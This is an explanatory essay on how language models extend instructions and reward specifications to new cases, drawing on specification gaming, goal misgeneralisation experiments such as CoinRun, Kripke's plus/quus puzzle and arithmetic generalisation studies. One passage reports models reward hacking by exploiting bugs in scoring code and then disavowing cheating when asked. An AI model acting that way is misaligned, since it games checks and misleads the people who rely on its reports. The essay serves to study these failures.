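# How language models generalise the intended meaning of instructions and reward specifications

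## What does it mean for a model to extend an instruction or a reward to a new case?

In machine learning, generalisation is how a trained system behaves on inputs it was not trained on. The term usually concerns accuracy. For example, a program that learned to recognise cats from ten thousand photographs should also recognise the cat in a new one. With language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generalisation also concerns meaning. Developers train these models with examples and with rewards, which are numerical scores for good behaviour, and people then tell them what to do in ordinary sentences. These instructions, examples and rewards cover a limited number of cases, but the person who provides them nearly always wants something in the others too. The intended meaning of an instruction or a reward is what that person wants done, including in cases they did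 not mention.

People had trouble conveying what they wanted long before computers. Economists study a version of this as the principal–agent problem, in which one person delegates a task to another whose understanding or incentives may differ. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) compares the difficulty in machine learning to this problem and to the story of King Midas, whose wish was granted exactly as he stated it.

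Suppose a user uploads five reports and writes, "Summarise these for me. Do the first one in three bullet points." The user hasn't said how to format the other four. They may want three bullet points for every report and mention the first only because the work starts there. Or they may want just the first kept short, perhaps because it is last year's report and included only for background, with fuller summaries of the rest. The instruction allows both readings, because "first" can mark the start of a series or pick out one member of it, and both lead to the same summary of the first report. Deciding between them takes information from outside the instruction, such as whether the summaries have to fit on a slide or what this user usually asks for. Examples leave the same ambiguity, since any finite set of them fits more than one rule.

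Models differ in how far they extend an instruction to new cases. *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic's guide for users of that language model, says the model "does not silently generalize an instruction from one item to another" and advises anyone who wants a format throughout to say so. Anthropic had already described an earlier version, Opus 4.7, as taking literally what its predecessors read loosely. Stating the scope settles whether the instruction applies to the second report, but the scope itself can be unclear, since "every section" may or may not include an appendix.

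### Meant, said and learned

In the example, three things can differ from one another: what the person meant, what the person said (or, in training, what earned a score), and what the system learned.

Rudner and Toner illustrate the separation with a robot and a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to carry the mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking it or anything else. The design specification is what the designer gives the robot, which might be a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. The formula contains no term for the mug's condition on arrival, so a robot that cracked the mug while putting it down could still score well. Similarly, managers who want their staff to understand a topic may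 require attendance at a yearly session, which employees sit through and mostly ignore. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses handier names from earlier work for the three levels: wishes, blueprint and behaviour.

What a system learned is the rule that its behaviour follows across old and new cases, but its behaviour in the old cases is often compatible with several rules. Shah and colleagues count a goal as consistent with a model's behaviour in some setting if the model can be viewed as doing well at that goal there, with no further tuning. The model need not represent the goal internally or want it. Several goals can pass this test at once. For example, if a model has so far summarised only the first report, in three bullets, its behaviour is consistent with both "three bullets for every report" and "three bullets for the first", and its summary of the second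 report is needed to tell them apart.

### How training shapes the model

A model has usually finished training by the time it receives an instruction, so how it handles the second report depends heavily on that training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training for general readers. A modern language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are the model's weights. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to improve its outputs.

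In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the model for weeks or months to predict the next word in an immense body of text. The model learns grammar, facts and a great deal about how people make and answer requests, but the developer scores only its predictions. Rudner and Toner treat next-word prediction as a powerful but imperfect proxy for what developers want, which is a sensible response to any prompt.

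Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A developer of medical software might use radiological images. The maker of an assistant might use requests paired with good replies. This shifts the weights so that similar replies become more likely, but nobody writes down everything that counts as similar.

Developers use human comparisons to assess qualities that no formula can capture, such as the helpfulness of a summary. People compare two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and it can score far more outputs than any group of people could read. Although the developer wants good summaries, the reward model gives high scores to the kind of summary that the raters picked.

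In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and receives a score for it, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more frequent. Researchers often call the model a policy, meaning a mapping from situations to actions. The score can come from a reward model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or from an automatic check, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem or a suite of tests for a piece of code. Automatic checks remove the rater's taste from the score, but they still depend on which tests somebody wrote, and a program can pass all of them and still fail in real use.

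### How the intended meaning gets lost

The simplest failure is misreading the instruction. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives the example of a programmer who writes "can you suggest some changes" and sometimes gets suggestions when they wanted the model to edit the code. The programmer meant more than they said, and the model guessed the rest wrong. Clearer wording, such as "change this function", often fixes this because it leaves less to guess.

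When a reward differs from what its designer wanted, the fault may be the designer's, because a system that simply pursues the score has not misunderstood anything. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and compare it to a student who copies another's homework to get the right answers. Work on language models more often uses the term reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

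A system can also learn the wrong goal when its specification was right in every case where anyone applied it. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice tended to meet her friends at restaurants, so booking a restaurant rightly earned approval. That record fits two goals, meeting where Alice prefers and meeting in restaurants. When the pandemic arrives and Alice would rather have a video call, an assistant with the restaurant goal keeps reserving tables. This is goal misgeneralisation, a term that applies only when the system is capable of doing the intended thing in the new situation but competently pursues something else. An assistant that crashed or booked at random would not qualify, and its failure would usually be less harmful. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes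 specification gaming, where the specification is incorrect, from goal misgeneralisation, where it is underspecified.

That distinction is harder to apply to real cases. Shah and colleagues discuss one where InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training had included few harmful questions, and it applied the rule "give an informative answer", which had worked for all the harmless ones. But the human labellers had been told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they might have preferred that answer, in which case the score was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that some labellers would have preferred it and others would not, and Shah and colleagues leave the question open.

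Some models correctly infer what is wanted but do something else. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation group METR, describes models that exploited bugs in the group's scoring code, although they showed awareness that users did not want this and disavowed cheating when asked. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points to many cases in 2026 that look deliberate. Such a failure is possible only if a model can represent an intention without acting on it, a distinction that Kwon's *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) makes explicit.

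A single system can fail in more than one of these ways. Alice's assistant may know that she prefers a video call and still argue for the restaurant, in which case it has learned the wrong goal and its correct reading of her preference makes no difference. It is also hard to tell from the output what went wrong. Suppose the user wanted bullets but the second report comes back as a two-page essay. The model may have taken the format instruction to apply only to the first report. Or it may have learned to write at length because long answers were always welcome in training. Or it may internally represent what the user wants and write the essay anyway. A clearer instruction would help if the model had misread the original, but would do little if it had already understood.

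### What a test score can show

A difference between the learned rule and the intended one can stay hidden until the inputs change. Inputs are in distribution when they are the kind that training contained or, more strictly, when they come from the same probability distribution as the training data. They are out of distribution when they differ in kind. For Alice's assistant, another dinner with another friend is in distribution, but the first week of a pandemic is not. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges that the boundary is blurry for language models, because pretraining includes so much text that few inputs are certainly new. It helps to consider each stage of training separately, since a model may have processed a lot of text about pandemics in pretraining but never have received a score for booking anything during one.

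Developers usually test a model on held-out data. They set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the part they kept back. This catches a model that merely memorised its examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, set out what it leaves undecided. Write *f* for a trained model, *P* for the distribution of the training data, and ℓ for the penalty on a wrong output. The model's risk is its average penalty,

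R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(X), Y)],

where the input X and its correct output Y come from *P*. A held-out test estimates this quantity and no other. If many different models have nearly the same low risk, training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily, and the test gives no way of telling which.

A held-out set drawn from *P* can reveal little about which of two rules a model has learned. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, the risks of the two rules differ by at most the probability that the rules disagree on an input from *P*. Suppose that before the pandemic Alice preferred a video call on one evening in ten thousand. "Restaurants" and "where Alice prefers" then differ in accuracy by at most a hundredth of one per cent, and a held-out set of a hundred evenings would contain no video call about 99 times in 100. A larger set helps slowly, and it does not help at all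 if the rules never disagree on *P*.

Sometimes a model that learns the wrong rule even scores higher on held-out data. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Because the ink reflected the doctors' judgement, using it could improve the network's score on similar photographs, including held-out ones. It would not help the network diagnose patients whom no doctor had examined, since their lesions would have no ink around them.

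Choosing a model for unfamiliar conditions therefore requires a further assumption, a point that *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes in general terms. One response is a stress test, a set of inputs designed to probe a particular expectation, such as the same request made once when Alice is well and once when she is ill. Another is to collect test data from a new source, but this is less dependable than it looks. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that question-answering datasets from different sources often share the same shortcuts, which are features that happen to predict the answer without being part of the task. A model can then pass the new test by using the old shortcut. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) compared several out-of-distribution test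 sets, controlling for performance on familiar data. They found that whether success on one test set went with success on another depended strongly on the model.

A test can distinguish two rules only on inputs where they give different answers, so the test's writer has to look for such inputs, usually with the alternative rule in mind. In 2019, that would have meant thinking of a reason for Alice to stay at home.

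## Why do examples never settle which rule was meant?

If Alice is ill one evening, her assistant's behaviour can show whether it learned to book restaurants or to arrange what she prefers. But the assistant may still follow her preference only on weekdays, or only while her friends live in the same city. A tester who thinks of these rules can add a case for each, but any finite set of examples will still fit several rules equally well, and those rules will disagree on other cases. This problem is called underdetermination.

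Such rules are easy to build. Take the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. The obvious rule makes the *n*th number 2*n*, so the sixth is 12. But consider

2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5)/120.

For each of the first five numbers, one of the brackets is zero, so the rule gives the same series. The sixth number, however, is 13. Changing the 120 can produce any other sixth number, and adding another bracket, (*n* − 6), does the same for the seventh.

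In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a teacher who trains a pupil to "add 2" and checks the work up to 1000. Past 1000, the pupil writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and, when the teacher objects, insists on having gone on in the same way. The examples up to 1000 fit both the teacher's continuation and the pupil's. Repeating the instruction doesn't help if the pupil takes "add 2" to mean adding 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) quotes Wittgenstein's paradox that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", since with enough ingenuity anything a person does can be read as obeying it.

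### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke developed the paradox into an argument about meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57, and now works out 68 + 57. She answers 125. An imaginary sceptic tells her that the answer should have been 5, because what she always meant by "plus" was a different function, quus:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57;
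*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

Every sum she has ever done fits both addition and quus. The number 57 is arbitrary. Anyone has added only finitely many pairs of numbers, so there is always a version of quus that matches addition on all of those pairs and differs from it just beyond the largest numbers they have added.

She might reply that she learned a method, not a list of sums. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps, pushes them together and counts the result. The sceptic then asks what she meant by "count", since she has only counted heaps up to a certain size. Any explanation of the method uses more words, and she has used each of those in only finitely many cases too.

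Nelson Goodman had already raised a similar puzzle about prediction. Call a thing grue if someone observes it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about the first emerald out of the ground after that date. (W. V. O. Quine described a linguist with the same trouble over a single word, "gavagai", which a speaker utters as a rabbit runs past.)

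Doubt about induction, which goes back to David Hume, concerns whether the cases we have observed support a conclusion about those we haven't. Kripke's sceptic instead asks which fact makes it true that the woman meant plus. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, stresses that the sceptic allows that she may have a perfect memory and know every fact about her own mind and past behaviour. If she still can't find a fact that makes it true, more evidence won't help, and perhaps there is no such fact. Not everyone accepts this reading. Hannah Ginsborg, for example, takes the challenge to be about knowledge.

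Both questions come up when a developer trains a model. A developer who supplies sums usually knows they want addition, and their worry is Goodman's question of whether the model will extend the sums in that way. After training, the developer can inspect every weight and repeat every test and still face Kripke's question of what makes it correct to describe the model as adding.

### What more examples do to the odds

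Probability theory gives an exact form of the difficulty. Write *D* for the examples. By Bayes' rule,

P(plus | *D*) / P(quus | *D*) = [P(plus) / P(quus)] × [P(*D* | plus) / P(*D* | quus)].

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, which is how much more probable the learner considered plus than quus before seeing any examples. The second compares how well the two rules predict the examples. If both predict every example perfectly, both of its terms are 1, so the ratio is 1. A learner that starts at 1000 to 1 in favour of plus is still at 1000 to 1 after ten sums with numbers below 57, or after ten million, and the same is true of a learner that starts at 1000 to 1 in favour of quus. As long as the rules agree on the examples, the learner's preference between them depends only on the prior.

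A sum on which the rules disagree changes the odds between them a lot. Suppose a learner starts at 1000 to 1 for quus, and allows a one per cent chance that a misprint has put the plus answer in place of the quus answer. Reading "68 + 57 = 125" multiplies the odds for plus by 0.99/0.01, which is 99, and leaves quus ahead by only about 10 to 1. A second such sum puts plus ahead by about 10 to 1, which ten million sums on which the rules agree could not do. But the two sums count only against this version of quus. A version that departs from addition at 1,000 predicts both sums as well as plus does, so its odds against plus haven't changed.

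A prior is one way to describe a learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it favour one rule over another when both fit the data. A neural network's design and training procedure lead it to learn some fitting rules more readily than others, even though it contains no list of rules with probabilities.

### Replies to the sceptic

One reply appeals to dispositions, or what a person would do if asked. The woman means plus if she is disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57, and to give the sum in other cases, even if nobody asks. This rules out a version of quus that departs from addition at 57, and the check is easy with a trained model because one can run it. But dispositions are also finite. Nobody is disposed to add two numbers that would take longer than a lifetime to read, so a version of quus that departs from addition only there matches everything she would ever do. Simon Blackburn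 answered that a glass is fragile even on Alpha Centauri, where nobody will ever strike it. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person who could add numbers that long might need a brain the size of the universe. A language model has a similar limit in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

Dispositions also include mistakes. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We would normally say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong, but if dispositions fix meaning, Smith is correctly computing some other function. Likewise, whatever a model did would be right by its own rule. Dispositions help predict what a system will do, but the standard for calling its answer an error has to come from somewhere else.

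Simplicity seems to favour plus, since quus needs an extra clause. The philosopher David Lewis thought this was basically right, and called quadding "worse by a disjunction". But what counts as simple depends on the vocabulary. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", "green" needs a clause about dates. Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, whatever the language, but Boghossian sees no obvious sense of "natural" that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions.

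A prior that favours simple rules works for a practical learner when the teacher happens to share it, but it goes wrong when the intended rule contains an exception. Suppose a car park charges £3 an hour up to a daily maximum of £15. The charges for one to four hours are £3, £6, £9 and £12, and the simplest continuation makes eight hours cost £24. The correct charge is £15, because the intended rule, like quus, matches the simpler one only up to a threshold.

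Learning in the limit is a weaker standard, under which the learner may revise its guess as often as it needs to, provided it eventually settles on the right one. For example, to judge whether all the numbers in an endless sequence are positive, it can assume that they are and change its mind at the first negative number. A similar approach works for quus. Suppose a learner gives plus some positive probability and spreads the rest over versions of quus that depart from addition at 1, at 2, at 3 and so on. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the total for versions with thresholds above *N* shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. As the examples extend to larger numbers and still match addition, the learner's confidence in plus therefore approaches certainty. Repeating small sums doesn't have this effect. The learner can never know, though, that it has made its last revision. Barman, Naim and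 Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, add that the argument assumes words like "all" and "positive" keep their meaning as the sequence gets longer, which the sceptic disputes.

A designer can also build a bias into the learner. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) starts from quus and describes list operations whose results on short lists determine their results on longer ones. Reversal is one such operation, because deleting some items and then reversing the rest gives the same list as reversing first and then deleting those items. This symmetry rules out an operation that reverses short lists but scrambles long ones. Examples on short lists can therefore settle the rule if someone knows that the intended operation has the symmetry, but they can't learn that from the examples.

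Kripke answered that a way of extending a rule is correct because it survives a community's practice of correction. This practice supplies a standard outside the learner, but Barman and colleagues point out that a benchmark contains only a fixed record of it.

### Addition beyond the trained lengths

Barman and colleagues (October 2026) apply the sceptic's argument to testing. They argue that training gives a model finitely many examples of a rule's use, and a benchmark adds only finitely many more, even if it includes out-of-distribution inputs, so a high score cannot establish that the model has mastered the rule. The logic is hard to fault, but it applies equally to school exams. A high score is still evidence against the particular rival rules that would have led the model to fail the test.

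An experiment with addition illustrates the argument. Small language models were fine-tuned on 50,000 sums with numbers up to a fixed length, then tested on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model and method | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy at trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, plain text | 6 digits | 36.4% | 0% | 0% |
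| OPT-125M, column decoder | 6 digits | 100% | 59.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, plain text | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Abacus positions | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B, plain text | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

The plain OPT model never mastered the sums it trained on, so its scores of zero mean little. Lucie is a better example because it was nearly perfect up to 30 digits and mostly wrong at 31 and 32. The column decoder gives the network each number already split into columns of digits, while the Abacus method labels each digit with its column. The Abacus labels contain no instruction about carrying, but with them Qwen3-0.6B got about a third of the sums right at lengths where the plain version got none. The examples covered the same lengths in both cases, but the labels changed the model's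 inductive bias.

The collapse doesn't show that these models learned a function like quus. Quus has a definite value past its threshold, and an exact-match score doesn't show whether the wrong answers follow any rule. Longer sums also test whether the network can represent longer numbers, and Barman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate this ability from applying the rule. They found that better internal information was not enough to produce correct answers. Extra training on numerical features let a simple probe recover the last digit of the sum from Llama-3.2-1B's internal state 84.8 per cent of the time, up from 12.7, but accuracy on numbers three or four digits too long rose only from zero to 0.1 per cent.

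### Finding a formula and using it

The same researchers then tested whether models can form a general rule and apply it, and scored the two abilities separately. They used ten open-weight models, ranging in size from SmolLM2-135M to Llama-3.1-70B and including Qwen and OLMo models. None was near the frontier in late 2026, and the researchers switched off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning.

Each of 214 school word problems was paired with another that had the same structure but a different story. In one, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write the formula, (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*, and then apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the others at $17. The answer is $3,485. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6 and 90.2 per cent when they solved the second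 problem directly, but 86.9 and 72.0 per cent when they had to use their own formula. An ordinary benchmark, which tests only direct solving, would have missed most of the difference between them.

The gap between finding a formula and using it widened with larger numbers. When the largest quantity in each problem had 13 digits, Llama-3.1-70B still wrote the right formula more than 85 per cent of the time but reached the right answer only 2.3 per cent of the time. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell to 43.5 per cent. Most of that loss probably came from the arithmetic rather than from a failure to grasp that a formula holds for any numbers. In a control in the same study, Qwen3-32B was given the same labelled quantities and asked for the answer directly, and it scored 45.3 per cent, about the same as with the formula.

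In a further experiment, the researchers gave the models a complete digit-by-digit procedure for column addition and asked them to write down every intermediate state. On five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right but recorded the procedure correctly in only 24 of those. Asked for 55900 + 40560, it correctly answered 96460, but the states it had written down led to 100000. It evidently reached the sum by some other method, so its correct answer was not evidence that it had followed the rule it was given.

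### Slips on long sums

People also make mistakes on long sums. When a bookkeeper gets a 35-digit addition wrong, nobody concludes that the bookkeeper means something other than "plus". Perhaps a model has likewise grasped the right rule and sometimes fails to apply it correctly.

A system can often fail at a long task even though it carries out nearly every step correctly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) consider a task in which each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and a single error ruins the result. The chance of completing *t* steps is *p*^*t*, which falls to one half after about ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. That is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy per step, and 693 at 99.9 per cent. To test execution separately from planning, they gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them which words to look up, and had them keep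 a running total. Models still failed on long runs, even though they had been given the plan. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) likewise found that models' average accuracy on written-out arithmetic procedures was about 43 percentage points lower at 95 steps than at 5.

The pattern of errors can help distinguish a slip from a different rule. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. Accuracy fell with length for all of them, though Gemini did far better when it could run code. Many errors occurred where a column added up to 9 or 10, just below or just at the point where a carry is needed. For several models, these errors were scattered much as if each such column had the same independent chance of error, which is what we would expect from someone who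 knows how to carry but sometimes slips. Other errors had more structure. GPT-5 did better when the length was a multiple of three, apparently because its software splits long numbers into groups of three digits before the network processes them. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models have no reliable implementation of addition, but the scattered carrying errors don't seem to me to be evidence of a wrong rule.

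The collapse in the table is too steep to be explained by independent slips. If Lucie made slips at a constant rate per digit, a model that was right on 98.6 per cent of sums up to 30 digits would still be right on well over 90 per cent at 32 digits. It scored 13.6 per cent at 31 and 32. Either the rule itself or the ability to keep track of columns it had never had to use failed at the edge of the training range. In practice, one can check for slips by seeing whether the errors shrink when the system gets the equivalent of paper, time and a second attempt, although a sceptic can always define a function that includes the slips.

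For newer models, examples often do settle which rule was meant. Sinha and colleagues found that models answering without intermediate reasoning made more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes were in the context, but models that reasoned first did not. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go and Claude 4 Sonnet could carry out 432. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a scrambling function in which one wrong bit spoils the result, through 196 dependent steps. Software did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four numbers correctly from each step to the next. On one provider's servers, 34 of 105 sessions reached a final answer, and 21 of those answers were exactly right. When the researchers removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, it nearly always failed. Some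 errors were not random, as seven long runs skipped exactly the same eight rounds.

Frontier models have since improved at plain arithmetic. In sanand0's informal test, *LLM Mental Math* (2025), models did seven multiplications five times each, the hardest with two nine-digit numbers. No model solved that one in May 2025. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Writing out the steps still matters a great deal. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solve over 90 per cent of three-digit multiplications without doing so, but even frontier models can't solve five-digit ones that way. The results from Toulouse therefore describe small models that wrote out few of their steps. The logical argument doesn't depend on those results, and the perfect scores on 35 multiplications don't affect it.

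### Training data that show a rule in use

If a rule's wording and a list of examples both leave gaps, a developer might try to record more of what people rely on to fill them. Perez Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, take this idea from Wittgenstein. On their account, people follow rules in similar ways because they share training, social groups and a culture, and they need this shared background even in mathematics. Developers who leave it out tend to patch the wording, either by adding exceptions after something goes wrong or by listing everything else they care about in advance. For example, a machine told to pack as many oranges as possible into a crate may squash them. If the developer forbids squashing, the machine may damage the fruit in another way. No list covers every case, and people read the same list differently.

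One proposal is to combine commands in the training data with what people did in response to them in many different situations and facts about the people involved. A model could learn from records of people who understand one another giving and carrying out commands. It could also act and have a trainer mark the result as satisfactory or not. The trainer would not explain the verdict, because the model could misread the explanation too. Alternatively, developers could train separate models for groups of people who expect different things.

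The paper reports no experiment. Its advice on variety is sound in terms of the odds, because a new situation can eliminate rules that ten million familiar ones do not. Information about the speaker would help when two people mean different things by the same words, since the model could learn both rules and when each applies. The word "satisfactory" alone is weaker feedback, because it fits every rule that would have led to the same action. The paper also contrasts flexible people with machines that process symbols rigidly. That description fits a calculator better than a language model, which has already learned a great deal about human practice from text.

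Perez Escobar and Sarikaya accept that none of this covers a situation nobody has met before. In a chess tournament with one minute for each move, a player might accidentally knock over some pieces and spend time putting them back. The people who wrote the rule may never have thought about whether that time counts, in which case there is no intended answer for examples to convey. The organisers can make a new rule on the spot, but it will have gaps too.

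## Which of the fitting goals does training select?

Even when several rules fit the training examples, a trained system does one particular thing in a new case. Alice's assistant either books the restaurant or sets up the video call. Training has in effect selected one of the rules that fit, and which one depends on the learner's inductive bias. Researchers have studied this selection mostly in small computer games, where they can move the intended goal away from the other goals that fit the examples and see where the agent goes.

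### A wrong goal with the skill intact

The assistant that kept booking restaurants was a case of goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines this precisely for agents trained by reinforcement learning. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if, in a changed environment, it earns little of R, the reward it trained on, but still acts capably, as if it were maximising some other reward R′. This can only happen if training was varied enough to teach a real skill, since otherwise the agent memorises a sequence of moves. R′ must also have correlated with R during training and diverged from it in the changed environment.

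Shah and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the difference between losing a goal and losing a skill. An agent earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do so by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of skill. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot around the obstacles as smoothly as before and lost points at one sphere after another. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own score.

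"Acting capably" can be defined exactly in a very small world. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path through a grid: that an agent was heading for some square, or that a "device" was reacting to its surroundings with no goal. The agent explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the square where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The method needs a list of every possible goal, so it is impractical outside toy examples. Shah and colleagues' looser definition covers any kind of learner and counts a system as able to do the intended task if a little tuning would be enough.

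### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts on the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall, so pursuing the coin and running right earned the same reward. When they put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

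The agents still picked up many coins, because a character running right often bumps into one. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the altered levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent could have done better because it was better at dodging monsters and lava. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent earned almost the same reward as before.

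Other goals, such as "run to the wall", fit the training levels as well as "run right" does. To tell these two apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, which fits "run right". But the training method also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward lies ahead, and its estimate was highest just before the wall. The critic had therefore learned a different substitute for the coin from the one learned by the part of the agent that chooses actions.

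Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to go after coins anywhere.

In other experiments, agents kept wrong goals even though their training contained evidence against them. In a maze version, the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right-hand corner. Agents still headed for the corner after training in which the cheese could be anywhere in a small region around it, presumably because the corner was still a good place to start looking. Shah and colleagues trained another agent to collect apples in a world with monsters and protective shields. Each training episode lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone, when it could have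 been collecting apples. It had earned points for apples but never for shields, so its training contained the information that apples were the goal. But training corrects a goal only to the extent that pursuing it reduces reward, and an agent that overvalued shields lost very little reward in 25 steps.

The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 language model with 280 billion parameters, ten written examples of a computer evaluating sums such as *j* + *o* − 6. Every example had two unknowns, and the computer requested both values before answering. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns, but for 6 + 2, which has none, it output "What's 6?" The prompt began with the statement that the computer gives the answer once it knows all the variables. The examples fitted both this rule and the rule "ask something, then answer",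 and Gopher's replies followed the second.

These experimenters mostly designed their tasks to produce the failure, so the results show that it can happen but reveal little about how often it does. Shah and colleagues also point out that we cannot use the idea of goal misgeneralisation to predict which goal an agent will learn.

### Colour, shape and luck

Langosco and colleagues offer a partial prediction that training will favour a substitute goal that is easier to learn than the intended one, or that comes up more often during training. In one of their games, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When tested in levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

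An outside observer can't easily guess which goal is easier for a network to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which suggests that colour matters more than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and explained the result differently. A screen makes yellow from red and green light, and the network receives the image as separate red, green and blue channels. It can therefore detect a yellow line from either the red or the green channel, and nothing in training favours one over the other.

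The agents in each batch differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and, in this case, the sequence of training levels. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, some agents preferred the gem and many preferred the line. With plain black backgrounds, the agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one. Which of these two lines an agent chose accounted for a little over half of the variation in apparent preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents on a white line and found that exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, though it was still highly competent. A single training run is therefore weak evidence about what a training procedure teaches.

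### Brown and Young's maze agents

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tries to predict what an agent will pursue in a new situation from its training history. The agents are small convolutional networks, a type built for processing images, that move through mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Each training maze in the main analysis contains one goal, such as a red cross. The agent gains 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. Three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring) make 12 possible goals.

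Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal. They then copied each agent eight times and trained every copy further on a different red or black goal. This gave 12 one-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents, 108 in all. In each test, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps. For the tests they added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. That made 24 objects and therefore 276 pairs, and each agent ran 100 mazes for every pair.

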